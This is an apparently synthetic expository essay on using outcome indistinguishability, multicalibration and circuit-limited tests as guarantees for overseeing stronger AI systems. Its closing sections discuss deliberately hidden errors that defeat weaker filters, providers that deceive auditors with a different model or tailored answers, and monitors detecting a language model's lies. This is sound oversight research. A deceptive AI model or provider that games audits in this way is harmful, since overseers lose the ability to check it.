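# Choosing the distinguisher class for AI oversight

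## What an indistinguishability guarantee promises in oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which refers to systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that an oversight method must stay reliable even when overseers cannot reproduce the reasoning they are assessing.

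Companies already face a mild version of this. At Meta, code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents accounting for more than 80% of the rise, and the share of changes reviewed within a day fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the company built in response. A machine-learned model gives every change a risk score, and a low-scoring change that also passes a series of other checks can enter the codebase without waiting for a human reviewer. More than 331,000 changes have entered this way. The leading AI developers are handing supervision itself to machines, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify such oversight.

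An indistinguishability guarantee means that no test in a chosen class can tell the AI's account of the world from what really happens. Correct answers in every case would be better, but an overseer who could confirm them would hardly need the AI, so this weaker guarantee is a more reasonable demand. The idea comes from cryptography, where a string of bits counts as random enough if no efficient procedure can tell it from a truly random one. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to predictions.

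*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explicitly links outcome indistinguishability to oversight. Exact probabilistic reasoning can take exponential time, so the institute expects that formal results about AI systems that reason this way will have to use something weaker, and it names outcome indistinguishability as a candidate. As a first guess, it suggests a similar definition of honesty, in which no small circuit (a computation with few logic gates) should do much better than chance at telling an AI's correct runs from its incorrect ones.

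### The definition

A case, x, is one thing the AI has to judge, such as a patient, a loan application or a code change. The predictor, p, is the AI system treated as a function that gives each case a probability, p(x). The reference outcome, y, is the value, 1 or 0, taken as true in the comparison. It can come from a later event, an expert's verdict or the overseer's own verdict, and any errors in it carry over to the guarantee.

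The predictor can also generate an outcome ỹ for each case x, which is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. This gives two datasets containing the same cases, one with the real outcomes and the other with the generated ones.

A distinguisher, or test, is a procedure A that sees a case and an outcome and answers yes (1) or no (0). Its advantage is the difference between how often it says yes on the real pile and how often it says yes on the generated one. Now fix a class of tests and a tolerance ε. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if

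for every test A in the class, |Pr(A(x, y) = 1) − Pr(A(x, ỹ) = 1)| ≤ ε.

The guarantee covers only tests in the class. The result of each test depends on the difference in how often the distinguisher outputs "yes" on the two piles, so too many yeses on the generated pile are as bad as too few. Dwork and colleagues contrast their distinguishers with the tests in the older forecasting literature, which a forecaster tries to pass as often as possible.

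An indistinguishability guarantee compares outcomes, even though the AI supplies probabilities, because nobody can observe the true probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey, starts from the point that true probabilities are accessible only through outcomes, so closeness to them cannot serve directly as the standard. For example, a code change turns out faulty or sound, but no record shows that it had a 10% chance of being faulty. The definition works even if the fault was certain from the moment someone typed the code.

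### Ten thousand code changes

Suppose an AI reviews 10,000 code changes and gives each a 10% chance of being faulty. Exactly 1,000 turn out to be faulty, so the estimate is correct on average. But 1,000 of the changes touch login code, and 400 of those are faulty, which leaves 600 faulty changes among the other 9,000.

The simplest test ignores the change and outputs yes whenever the outcome is "faulty". It outputs yes on 1,000 of 10,000 real outcomes, a rate of 0.10, and at the same rate on the generated outcomes. Its advantage is therefore zero, and it does not detect that login changes are four times as risky as the AI's figure implies.

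A second test checks whether a change touches login code and is faulty. In the real outcomes, 400 of the 10,000 changes meet both conditions, a rate of 0.04. In the generated outcomes, each of the 1,000 login changes has a 10% chance of a fault, so about 100 changes meet both conditions, a rate of 0.01. The advantage is the difference, 0.03. If the class contains only these two tests, the predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.05 and fails at 0.02.

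Here, even a tolerance of 0.05 lets through an AI that is wrong by 30 percentage points about login code, which protects everyone's accounts. This happens because advantage is a rate over all 10,000 changes, and login code makes up only a tenth of them. Dividing the advantage by the group's share gives the error within the group: 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3. The test "touches other code and is faulty" also has an advantage of 0.03 (a rate of 0.06 on real outcomes against 0.09 on generated ones), but that error is spread over nine tenths of the changes, so it comes to about 3 points. An overseer who looks only at advantages cannot tell a large error in a small group from a small error in a large group.

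The same thing could happen in practice at Meta. Adams and colleagues report that changes which went through the automated route needed reverting a third as often as other changes, and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Those are averages over changes that the system had selected as low risk, so they are weak evidence about any particular kind of code. Meta also runs a finer check. Much of its AI-written code comes from "runbooks", which are stored instructions for one type of change, and a runbook qualifies for the automated route only if its changes caused no production incidents and few were reverted in the last 60 days. In effect, Meta chose a class of group tests with one group per runbook. This check could miss a weakness in login code that is spread across many runbooks.

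### Groups, and calibration within groups

The login test follows a recipe that works for any group S of cases: say yes when x is in S and the outcome is 1. A predictor that does well on all such tests has a property called multiaccuracy, which means that its predictions are right on average within every group in a given family. In symbols, with E for an average and α for the error allowed,

for every group S in the family, |E(y | x ∈ S) − E(p(x) | x ∈ S)| ≤ α.

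The left-hand side is the group error from the example, which is the advantage divided by the group's share. Setting the tolerance to α times the smallest group's share therefore keeps every group error at or below α.

Dwork and colleagues also proved that tests can be translated into groups. Any deterministic test that receives only the case and the outcome defines two groups: the cases where it accepts an outcome of 1, and the cases where it accepts an outcome of 0. The test's advantage cannot exceed the sum of the predictor's errors on those two groups. Deciding whether a case belongs to either group is about as hard as running the test. For such tests, choosing a class is therefore equivalent to choosing a family of groups.

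Definitions in the literature differ in scale, so comparing results across papers can be misleading. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) defines multiaccuracy without dividing by the group's share. It bounds |E(c(x)(y − p(x)))|, where c can be any function in the chosen class with values between −1 and 1. For a single group, c(x) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. The AI's error on login code is 0.03 on this scale and 0.3 on the scale of Dwork and colleagues.

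Being right on average within a group is still compatible with nonsense about its members. Imagine a second AI that gives half of the login changes, picked at random, an 80% chance of being faulty and the other half a 0% chance. It gives every other change one chance in fifteen, which is the correct rate for them. Its average over login code is 40%, exactly right. But of the 500 changes marked 80%, only about 200 are faulty, and so are about 200 of the 500 marked as safe. Multicalibration rules this out. Within every group in the family, cases given probability v must turn out true about a fraction v of the time:

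for every group S and every value v that the predictor gives there, |E(y | x ∈ S, p(x) = v) − v| ≤ α.

(The formal definition exempts values so rare within a group that no modest sample could settle them.)

The matching test needs access to the prediction as well as the case and the outcome. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access, and this is one level above access to outcomes alone. For the second AI, the combination "touches login code, was marked 80%, and is faulty" occurs at a rate of 0.02 on real outcomes and 0.04 on generated ones. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) treats multicalibration this way, as a finite list of tests on the case and the prediction.

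The finer slices also require a tighter tolerance, and checking a tighter tolerance takes more labelled cases (cases whose reference outcome is known). Suppose the smallest group holds a tenth of all cases and the overseer wants errors of at most 0.1. A tolerance of 0.01 is enough for multiaccuracy. For multicalibration, with predictions rounded to ten possible values, the conversion that Dwork and colleagues prove uses a tolerance of 0.0001.

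Ordinary calibration drops the groups and requires only that, over the whole population, cases given probability v turn out true a fraction v of the time. Gopalan and Hu show that this is also a form of indistinguishability, against tests that use the prediction and the outcome but not the case itself. It is a weak form, because anyone who always predicts the average is perfectly calibrated, including the first AI with its flat 10%.

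Calibrated multiaccuracy is an intermediate guarantee that requires multiaccuracy over a family of groups and calibration over the whole population. It would catch the second AI's error, because only login changes are marked 80%, so the error appears in the whole population. It could miss the same error if enough other changes were also marked 80% and were faulty more often than that.

### Why not use every test?

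The definition requires a predictor to pass every test in the class, so any predictor that passes a larger class also passes the smaller one it contains, at the same tolerance. Adding tests can therefore strengthen the guarantee but not weaken it.

An extra test sometimes adds nothing. "Touches login code and is sound" always has the same advantage as "touches login code and is faulty", because the two tests divide the same 1,000 changes between them. But a test that returns yes for both faulty login changes and sound changes elsewhere adds a good deal. On real outcomes it returns yes for 400 plus 8,400 changes, a rate of 0.88. On generated outcomes it returns yes for about 100 plus 8,100, a rate of 0.82. Its advantage is 0.06, so the first AI, which passed at 0.05 against the simpler tests, now fails. The advantage is larger because the combined test adds the AI's underestimate of faults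 in login code to its overestimate of faults elsewhere.

A predictor can pass every test in a class that seems reasonable and still be wrong about every case. Casacuberta and colleagues give an example in which each case has k yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely, and the outcome is 1 exactly when an odd number of the features are "yes". The predictor gives every case a probability of one half, so every prediction is off by a half. Yet any test that uses fewer than k features has an advantage of exactly zero, because the features it leaves out make the outcome equally likely to be 0 or 1. A test that uses all k features can check whether the outcome matches the count, and it accepts real outcomes always and generated ones half the time. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be incorrect and still pass every efficient test.

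One remedy is to put every possible test into the class. The class then includes a test for each group of cases, however arbitrary, including the group of all cases where the prediction is too low and the group of all cases where it is too high. The advantages of these two tests add up to the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. A predictor that passes the full class at tolerance ε must therefore be within 2ε of the true probabilities on average.

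In the code example, the class of all tests includes one that uses a list of the 1,000 faulty changes and measures how often a change is both on the list and faulty. The rate is 0.10 for real outcomes and 0.01 for generated ones. An AI can pass tests like this only by identifying nearly all the faulty changes individually, and anyone able to run this test would already have the list. If the faults follow no pattern, nobody can predict them without first observing the outcomes of nearly all the cases. If they do follow a pattern, finding it may take more computation than anyone has. Requiring an AI to pass every test therefore amounts to requiring correctness, which the overseer could not check to begin with.

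A useful class has to include more than a test of the overall fault rate, but not a test for every conceivable list of changes. When the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees, choosing the class means working out which tests to include, who can run them, and how many labelled cases and how much computation they need.

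## Tests limited by circuit size

The standard choice in complexity theory and cryptography is to admit every test that a circuit of at most s gates can compute. A gate is an elementary operation on bits, such as AND, OR or NOT. A circuit is a fixed network of gates that takes the case and the outcome as a string of bits and outputs yes or no. This class appeals to an overseer because it includes every circuit within the size limit that can expose an error, and nobody has to list the tests or even think of them.

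A gate budget can sensibly allow a test for the odd-count pattern while excluding one that stores a list of the 1,000 faulty code changes. No test that ignores even one of the k features can detect the odd-count pattern, but checking it takes only about 4k gates, or about 200 for 50 features. For the list, numbering 10,000 changes takes 14 bits, comparing a change with one entry takes 13 AND gates, and the whole test takes about 14,000 gates. A budget of 5,000 would exclude it, unless the faults follow a pattern that lets a smaller circuit do the same job.

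### The regularity lemma

It is not obvious that any predictor of manageable size could pass so many tests, since the real outcomes may come from a process far too complicated to compute. In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that one always exists. Their result is known as the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. For small circuits it reads:

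for every target function g, every budget s and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a predictor p, of size at most s times a polynomial in 1/ε, on which every test with at most s gates has advantage at most ε.

The target function g gives each case its true probability. It can be anything, including a function picked at random, and the bound on the predictor's size does not depend on it. (The name comes from graph theory, where Szemerédi's regularity lemma splits any large, dense graph into a few parts, with edges between them that look random.)

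The proof is easier to follow with the outcome taken out of the test. For a test A, let f(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0). This is 1 where the test accepts only the outcome 1, −1 where it accepts only the outcome 0, and 0 where the outcome makes no difference. The advantage of A is then

|E[f(x)(g(x) − p(x))]|,

so a test exposes the predictor's errors to the extent that f lines up with them.

Trevisan and colleagues stress that passing does not make p a good approximation of g. It means roughly that no test in the class can separate the cases where p is too high from those where it is too low. But they also prove something more reassuring. Suppose every true probability is 0 or 1, and let r be any yes-or-no rule small enough that the test "the outcome matches r(x)" fits within the budget. Then any predictor that passes satisfies

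E|p(x) − g(x)| ≤ 2·E|r(x) − g(x)| + ε.

If some small rule predicts the outcomes perfectly, an AI that passes the test must be within ε of the truth on average. If the best small rule is wrong 5% of the time, an AI that passes at ε = 0.02 has an average error of at most 0.12. The bound is much less useful when no small rule does well. In the code example, a rule that calls every change sound is wrong 10% of the time, which gives a bound of 0.22. The AI that answers 10% for every change has an average error of 0.18, which is within that bound.

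So an overseer who knows that an AI passes also knows that it is not much worse than the best small rule. This is useful, but people use a stronger AI because they hope it will do far better than any small rule, and the lemma does not guarantee this.

### Correcting the predictor one failed test at a time

One of the two proofs that Trevisan and colleagues give builds the predictor directly, and Dwork and colleagues use the same method for outcome indistinguishability. It works like this:

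1. Start with p(x) = 1/2 for every case.
2. Look for a test in the class with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop, because p passes.
3. Otherwise, take that test's f, with its sign flipped if necessary so that E[f(x)(g(x) − p(x))] is positive. Add ε·f(x) to every prediction, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
4. Go back to step 2.

The procedure has to stop because each round reduces the squared error, E(g − p)². After the shift in step 3, this becomes

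E(g − p − εf)² = E(g − p)² − 2ε·E[f(g − p)] + ε²·E[f²].

The test's advantage was above ε, so the middle term subtracts more than 2ε². The last term adds back at most ε², since f is at most 1 in absolute value. The squared error therefore falls by more than ε². Cutting off at 0 and 1 cannot increase the error, because the true probabilities lie in that range.

A prediction of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so the squared error starts at 1/4 or less. It cannot go below zero, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) rounds. Trevisan and colleagues work on a scale from −1 to 1, where the squared error can start at 1, and get a bound of 1/ε². Dwork and colleagues shift by half the measured advantage instead of by ε, which changes only the constant. For ε = 0.02, the bound is 2,500 rounds on the −1 to 1 scale and 625 on the probability scale.

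None of this requires knowing g. Step 2 uses only real and generated outcomes, and the squared error falls by the same amount whether it is measured against the real outcomes or against g.

The starting point can be the AI that gives every code change a 10% chance of being faulty, instead of 1/2. Its squared error against the real outcomes is 0.09. Suppose the class has two tests, "is faulty" and "touches login code and is faulty", and the tolerance is 0.02. The first test has no advantage, but the second has an advantage of 0.03, which exceeds the tolerance, so the AI fails. For the login test, f is 1 on login changes and 0 on everything else. The correction raises the prediction for login changes from 10% to 12% without changing the others. The squared error falls by 2 × 0.02 × 0.03 − 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.00116, almost three times the guaranteed 0.0004.

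The login test now has an advantage of 0.028, still too high, so the procedure runs again. After five rounds, the prediction for login changes is 20% and the advantage is exactly 0.02, so the predictor passes. But the true rate is 40%, so two thirds of the original error remains. With a richer class, the procedure would continue, but for at most 0.09 / 0.0004 = 225 rounds from this starting point, whatever tests the class contained.

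The final predictor grows with the number of rounds, because each round adds two copies of a test, one given the outcome 1 and the other 0, and a little arithmetic. At ε = 0.02, the predictor contains at most 1,250 copies with s gates each. In general, its size is about s/ε², the bound that Dwork and colleagues state.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. The proof shows that a good predictor exists, but finding a failing test requires labelled cases and a search through an enormous number of circuits.

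### Why the predictor is larger than its tests

The predictor this procedure produces is about 1/ε² times as large as any test it passes. This suits an overseer weaker than the AI, since the tests are supposed to be small and the AI is allowed to be large. But the predictor might fail tests just above the size budget. A predictor of size s that could pass tests far larger than itself would be much better, because the overseer could rely on it even if someone later had more computing power.

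Trevisan and colleagues prove that for every s of at least n, where n is the number of bits in a case, there is a target function for which every predictor of size s fails some test of size at most s times a polynomial in n.

The target function is chosen at random from a family of hash functions, which scramble their input. One such family is the polynomials with roughly s coefficients. Any particular circuit with s gates has only a minute chance of matching the chosen function noticeably more often than random guessing would. There are about 2 to the power of s log s circuits of that size (up to a constant in the exponent), but the chance is small enough that, very probably, none of them does. Computing the function takes only about n·s gates, ignoring logarithms. The test "the outcome matches the function" is therefore not much bigger than s, yet every predictor of size s fails it badly.

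If the target is such a function and an AI gives every case a probability of one half, the AI is off by a half on every case. By the correlation bound in the proof, every test with s gates has an advantage of at most 0.05, while the slightly larger test has an advantage of 0.5.

An earlier version of the paper, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008), also has a counterexample built on randomness extractors, which are circuits that turn an uneven source of randomness into a nearly fair coin flip. An extractor can work for every sufficiently random source that a circuit of size C can generate, and still be only polynomially larger than C. But for some more complicated source that is just as random by the same measure, the extractor outputs heads every time. It therefore distinguishes that source from every imitation that a circuit of size C can generate. In 2018 Chen, Chung and Liao added a lower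 bound showing that a predictor that uses the tests only as black boxes has to call them on the order of 1/ε² times, so the correction procedure makes about as few calls as such a method can.

### Supersimulators

All three arguments seem to settle the matter. But Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, get around them by changing the order in which things are chosen. They prove that

for every g with values 0 and 1, every k and every ε > 0, there is a size s in a fixed interval, and a predictor of size at most s, on which every test with at most s^k gates has advantage at most ε.

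They call such a predictor a supersimulator. In the regularity lemma, s can be any number, and somebody can fix it before g is known. In the new theorem g comes first and s may depend on it. All that is known in advance is the interval, which runs from n to

(n + (log 1/ε)^O(1)) raised to the power k^(1/ε²).

The paper's own example has k = 100 and ε = 1/10. Suppose that g is so complicated that no circuit of size polynomial in n can approximate it well. There is still a predictor of polynomial size s that passes every test with up to s^100 gates, and s lies somewhere between n and n^(10^300). (The formula itself gives an exponent of about 100^100, or 10^200, so the paper's figure is a generous one.)

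The proof uses the correction procedure with one change. In each round, the search covers all tests up to the k-th power of the *current* predictor's size, so the class grows with the predictor. Correcting for a failed test still reduces the squared error by at least three quarters of ε² once the predictions have been rounded. At most 1/(3ε²) rounds can find a failing test, which is 33 at ε = 1/10, so some round must find none. The predictor at that point is the supersimulator. Which round it is depends on g, and the possible sizes run through roughly n, n^k, n^(k²) and so on, which is why the interval is so wide.

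The hash functions are not a problem here, because each one is chosen after the predictor's size is set. Someone who wants to defeat predictors of size s picks a polynomial with about s coefficients, but a somewhat larger predictor can compute that polynomial. A single target function can therefore be a problem at some sizes but not at all of them.

A test larger than the predictor can compute the prediction and check whether it is calibrated. A supersimulator passes such tests, so it is automatically calibrated (after rounding), and with slightly larger tests it is also multicalibrated. Under the definition Dwork and Tankala use, other known constructions of multicalibrated predictors call the tests about 1/ε⁴ times, compared with 1/ε² for multiaccuracy alone. At ε = 0.02, that is 6.25 million calls compared with 2,500, ignoring constants.

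The idea was implicit in Dwork and colleagues' earlier work on tests that read the predictor's code, but they did not highlight it. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Tankala (2026) give a new proof, write the interval as n to n^(k^O(1/ε²)), and use supersimulators to work out which properties of an unknown function a small circuit can check from a few labelled examples.

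That kind of theory works even if s is not fixed in advance, but for an overseer this is a serious problem. The available hardware or the reviewers' skills set the overseer's budget, while the right s depends on g, which the overseer does not know. The growing procedure would eventually find a suitable s, but each round can raise the size of the tests to the k-th power.

The circuit sizes are also too large to be practical. Any yes-or-no function of n bits has a circuit with at most about 2^n gates, so once the interval reaches 2^n the theorem is trivially true, because the predictor can be g itself. With an exponent of 10^300, the interval stops short of 2^n only if a single case is more than about 10^303 bits long. Asking for less still gives an impractical size. With k = 2 and a tolerance of 0.25, the bound in the proof is roughly n^32, which is 10^96 gates for cases of 1,000 bits.

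An overseer who has to fix s beforehand can therefore rely only on the regularity lemma. A predictor of size about s/ε² can pass every test of size s, but the lemma guarantees nothing about larger tests. Supersimulators mainly add a warning that an AI can pass tests far more powerful than itself and still be wrong. In the paper's example, the predictor passes tests of size s^100 even though no predictor of its size can be close to the truth.

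Dwork and Tankala mention a related 2024 result about neural networks. Minimising squared error over all networks of a given size automatically produces multicalibrated predictions, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. The intuition is similar, since accuracy can improve sharply only a limited number of times as the network grows. Here too the guarantee holds for most sizes but may not hold for the one chosen.

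### Tests nobody would run, and patterns that escape

An obvious objection to limiting tests by circuit size is that it still allows too many of them. There are roughly 2^10,000 circuits with at most 1,000 gates, and almost none of them is relevant to any decision anyone will ever make, so it is unclear why an AI should have to pass them all.

Part of the answer is that removing the useless tests would not improve the 1/ε² in either the bound on correction rounds or the regularity lemma. The bound does not depend on the number of tests, and the lemma holds for any class of tests, not only circuits. Some of the extra tests are also useful. No reviewer would naturally write down the combined test for faulty login changes and sound changes elsewhere, yet it caught an AI that the simpler tests had let through. When nobody knows in advance where a system goes wrong, it helps to use a class that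 does not depend on anyone's foresight.

The complaint is much stronger when applied to checking. The class contains every circuit within the size limit, including ones that nobody could find, such as a circuit with a secret password wired into it. An overseer who searches for a test that the AI fails and doesn't find one hasn't shown that the AI passes them all. The larger and less structured the class, the less such a search is likely to show. If the overseer knows which decisions depend on the AI's answers, most of the search is wasted.

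The opposite objection is that the class is too small, because it can completely miss patterns that take more than s gates to detect. With the hash functions, a test only slightly over the budget detects an enormous error, while every test within the budget detects almost nothing. But this counterexample is artificial and shouldn't be taken as a description of typical errors. Ordinary bugs in code have ordinary causes, and many of them probably leave traces that small tests can detect.

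But it fairly describes what someone could do on purpose. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some language models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones. An overseer facing errors deliberately hidden in this way cannot solve the problem by raising s, because s would have to approach the AI's computing power, which the overseer is assumed to lack.

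## How much of the AI system the tests may inspect

An overseer who cannot afford larger tests may still be able to show them more. Dwork and colleagues define four access levels and illustrate them with a medical board auditing a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving five years:

1. Outcomes only. The board receives patient files, each with a five-year outcome, and has to tell real outcomes from ones generated by the program's predictions.
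2. Outcomes with predictions. Each file also shows the probability that the program gave the patient.
3. Queries. The board can run the program on any patient it likes, including patients similar to the one in the file.
4. Code. The board can read the program itself.

When an AI reviews code changes, an overseer who sees only outcomes has a log of the changes and knows which ones turned out to be faulty. An overseer who also sees predictions has the AI's risk score for each change. With queries, the overseer can delete a suspicious line, resubmit the change and see whether the score moves. With code access, the overseer has the model's weights and the software that runs them.

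The first two levels correspond to multiaccuracy and multicalibration respectively. Queries and code go beyond both.

### Passing at one level and failing at the next

Suppose every code change has a 50% chance of being faulty, but an AI predicts either 0% or 100% for each one, using a rule that no small test can distinguish from random. If the tests have access to outcomes but not predictions, the AI passes, because the real outcomes and those generated from its predictions both look like coin flips. If the tests also have access to the predictions, a simple check of whether the outcome matches the prediction is enough to fail the AI. That check accepts every generated outcome but only half the real ones, an advantage of 0.5.

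Letting a test query the AI helps when the answer to one case bears on another. Suppose half the changes are single edits and half are bundles of two edits. A scrambled rule determines which single edits are faulty, and no test within the gate budget can tell its results from coin flips. A bundle is faulty when exactly one of its two edits is faulty, because two faulty edits cancel out, as when both ends of a conversion use the same wrong unit. The AI can compute the scrambled rule, so it judges all the single edits correctly, but it gives every bundle a 50% chance of being faulty.

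A test that sees only a bundle, its outcome and the 50% prediction can't tell real outcomes from generated ones. But a test with two queries can ask the AI about each edit, work out whether the bundle should be faulty, and compare that with the outcome. It accepts all the real outcomes for bundles and half the generated ones. Since bundles are half of all changes, its advantage is 0.25. The test never computes the scrambled rule. It uses the AI's ability on easy cases to check the AI on harder ones, which is useful to an overseer weaker than the AI.

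Access to the AI's code can matter if, for example, the faults follow a pattern set by a secret key. Suppose the code contains the key, but the AI answers 50% to every question. Queries then reveal nothing about the pattern, while a program that finds the key in the code can recompute the pattern and check the outcomes against it. This example only works if the list of tests was fixed beforehand. If the class contains every circuit up to some size, it already contains one with the key wired in, which doesn't need to read the code. Reading the code would help an overseer find that test, but the guarantee already covers it.

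Dwork and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that queries made in advance give a test no power beyond what it gets from the predictions. If a test makes all its queries before it receives the case and keeps a fixed number of bits from the answers, some circuit of the same size has those bits wired in. The extra power of queries comes entirely from follow-up queries about the case.

### The size of a predictor that passes

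The correction procedure from the previous section works at all four levels, but the resulting predictors differ enormously in size. The size is about s/ε² whether the tests use only outcomes or also use predictions. Using predictions adds almost nothing to the size because the test can reuse the answer the predictor has already computed for the case.

A query about another case needs a fresh copy of the predictor. Each correction runs the failed test twice, with q queries each time, and also keeps the old prediction. The new predictor therefore contains 2q + 1 copies of the old one, and after all the rounds its size is at most

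s · q^O(1/ε²).

At ε = 0.1, there are at most 33 rounds. Without queries, each round adds at most 3s gates, so the final predictor has at most about 100s gates. With two queries per test, the predictor grows roughly fivefold each round, and the bound on its final size exceeds 10^23 · s gates.

For code access, the price depends on how large the tests may become as the code gets longer. Tests of fixed size can't use much of a long program, and the bound stays at about s/ε². If their size may grow roughly as the square root of the code's length, the bound is about s/ε⁴. If it may grow as any fixed power of the code's length, each round raises the predictor's size to a fixed power, and the bound becomes

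n^(2^O(1/ε²)),

where n is the number of bits in a case. None of these bounds depends on how complicated the real outcomes are.

### Why queries are so demanding

Those are upper bounds, and a cleverer construction might do much better. Dwork and colleagues show that it probably can't when tests can query the predictor. Their main argument uses cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to one another. The best known methods for counting cliques of size k among N points take time N to a power proportional to k. If no randomised algorithm does substantially better, then there is a prediction problem, and a set of tests that each take about N³ steps and N queries, for which every predictor that passes at ε = 1/(100k) needs about N^(αk) steps, for some constant α. The exponent grows like 1/ε here and like 1/ε² in the upper bound, so a gap remains, but in both bounds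 the number of steps grows exponentially as 1/ε increases.

The proof makes the AI's answers about small cliques into a tool for checking its answers about larger ones. Let C_j(G) be the number of cliques of size j in a network G, and let G_v be the network formed by the neighbours of point v. Then

j · C_j(G) = the sum of C_(j−1)(G_v) over all points v.

For example, if four points are all connected to each other, each point has three neighbours with three links among them, so the sum over the four points is 12. Dividing by 3 gives the number of triangles, 4.

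A test for cliques of size j can therefore query the AI about cliques of size j − 1 in N smaller networks, add up the answers, divide by j and compare the result with the outcome. (Outcomes must be yes or no, so the proof uses single bits from which a test can reconstruct the count.) The test for the smallest cliques counts them directly. An AI that passes it must be right about most of those cases, so the next test can use its answers. The same step repeats for larger cliques, up to sizes that no test could count directly.

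The AI might still be wrong about exactly the networks a test needs. A 2018 result by Goldreich and Rothblum solves this by replacing each question with several questions about randomly generated networks. An AI that is right about most networks then gives the test a reliable answer about any particular network.

Another version of the result needs only the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory have no fast randomised algorithm. Under that assumption, there are fast tests that no fast predictor can pass. But the tolerance has to shrink as the cases get longer, and computing the real outcomes may take exponential time, so this version is further from ordinary prediction problems. Both lower bounds also apply to code access if the tests may be large enough to run the code.

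Dwork and colleagues find it potentially disturbing that a predictor may need so much computation just to pass simple tests. This helps an overseer, because in the clique example an AI can pass only by being right about counts the overseer could never make. But hard cases must break down into easier ones by a known rule, and the overseer must be able to check the easiest. Clique counting has this structure, but code review mostly doesn't, because nobody has a formula that derives the faults in a large change from the faults in its parts.

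### Testing many cases at once

A test that looks at a batch of cases can have a much larger advantage than one that looks at a single case. In the login example, the single-case test "touches login code and is faulty" has an advantage of 0.03. A batch test could take 1,000 randomly drawn changes and output yes if more than 20 are faulty login changes. A real batch contains about 40 such changes and a generated batch about 10, so the batch test's advantage is above 0.99, although the AI's error is the same.

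There is a limit to this effect. Dwork and colleagues prove that if every single-case test has an advantage of at most ε/m, then every test of the same size that sees m cases has an advantage of at most ε. To see why, start with a batch of m real outcomes and replace them with generated ones, one at a time. If the test's rate of saying yes changes by more than ε in total, at least one replacement must change it by more than ε/m. A single-case test can put its own case in that position and fill in the rest of the batch. (It needs sample cases and query access to do this, or a circuit with the other cases wired in.)

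A guarantee for batches of 1,000 requires the stricter tolerance, which multiplies the s/ε² bound by a million. If the tests can use queries, the factor of a million appears in the exponent.

Batches also make it easier to see how a distinguisher differs from a test in the forecasting literature. A procedure could estimate the fault rates of two programming teams from a batch, then reject the batch with a probability equal to the gap between them. If the real gap is 30 percentage points and the AI's predictions imply no gap, the procedure accepts real batches 70% of the time and generated ones nearly always. Used as a distinguisher, it detects the AI's error, even though it accepts generated batches more often than real ones.

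The true probabilities should almost always pass a forecasting test, whatever they are. The two-team procedure breaks this rule, because an honest forecaster would often fail it when the teams really differed. The rule also makes tests easier to game. Sandroni proved in 2003 that for any test that follows it, some forecasting algorithm that knows nothing about the weather it is predicting passes at least as often as the true probabilities are guaranteed to. An overseer who uses only tests that an honest AI would pass therefore misses some useful comparisons.

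### Whether auditors should get query access

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a prediction algorithm, not just see its past predictions. They have in mind tools such as the risk scores that courts use. AI companies now also face the question of how much access auditors should have.

After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days. The researchers could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

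The mathematical argument is sound, since auditors with the same computing power can run stronger tests if they can ask follow-up questions. But it applies only if the auditor is querying the same predictor that everyone else uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which also treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, because a platform could show one model to its users and another to the auditor, a case that *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses.

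A provider that recognises the audit questions can also change its answers to just those questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes hiding the audited cases in a much larger set, so that a provider that wants to pass a fairness audit has to improve its answers across the whole set. Records of past predictions, if they are genuine, have the advantage of showing what users actually received. An auditor should seek both these records and answers to audit questions, and check them against each other.

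Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and compared how well they did with different kinds of access. When the auditors estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups, seeing its internals reduced their average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was reasonably large. The kind of access mattered much more for detecting a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at this, however many queries they had.

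Access to a language model's internal activity helps an overseer detect its lies, but it is much less useful if the overseer doesn't know what to look for. Auditors trained on 100 transcripts with one layer of that activity did slightly better than auditors trained on 3,000 transcripts without it. Auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds (guessing would score 0.5).

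These experiments don't directly test the theorem about queries. The auditors used fixed sets of questions, and Goyal and colleagues leave adaptively chosen questions as an extension.

Others, including Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, think queries are not enough. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that even adaptive queries can fail when unsafe behaviour depends on a hidden context that the evaluation rarely samples. It also proves that probing the model's internals can overcome this limit.

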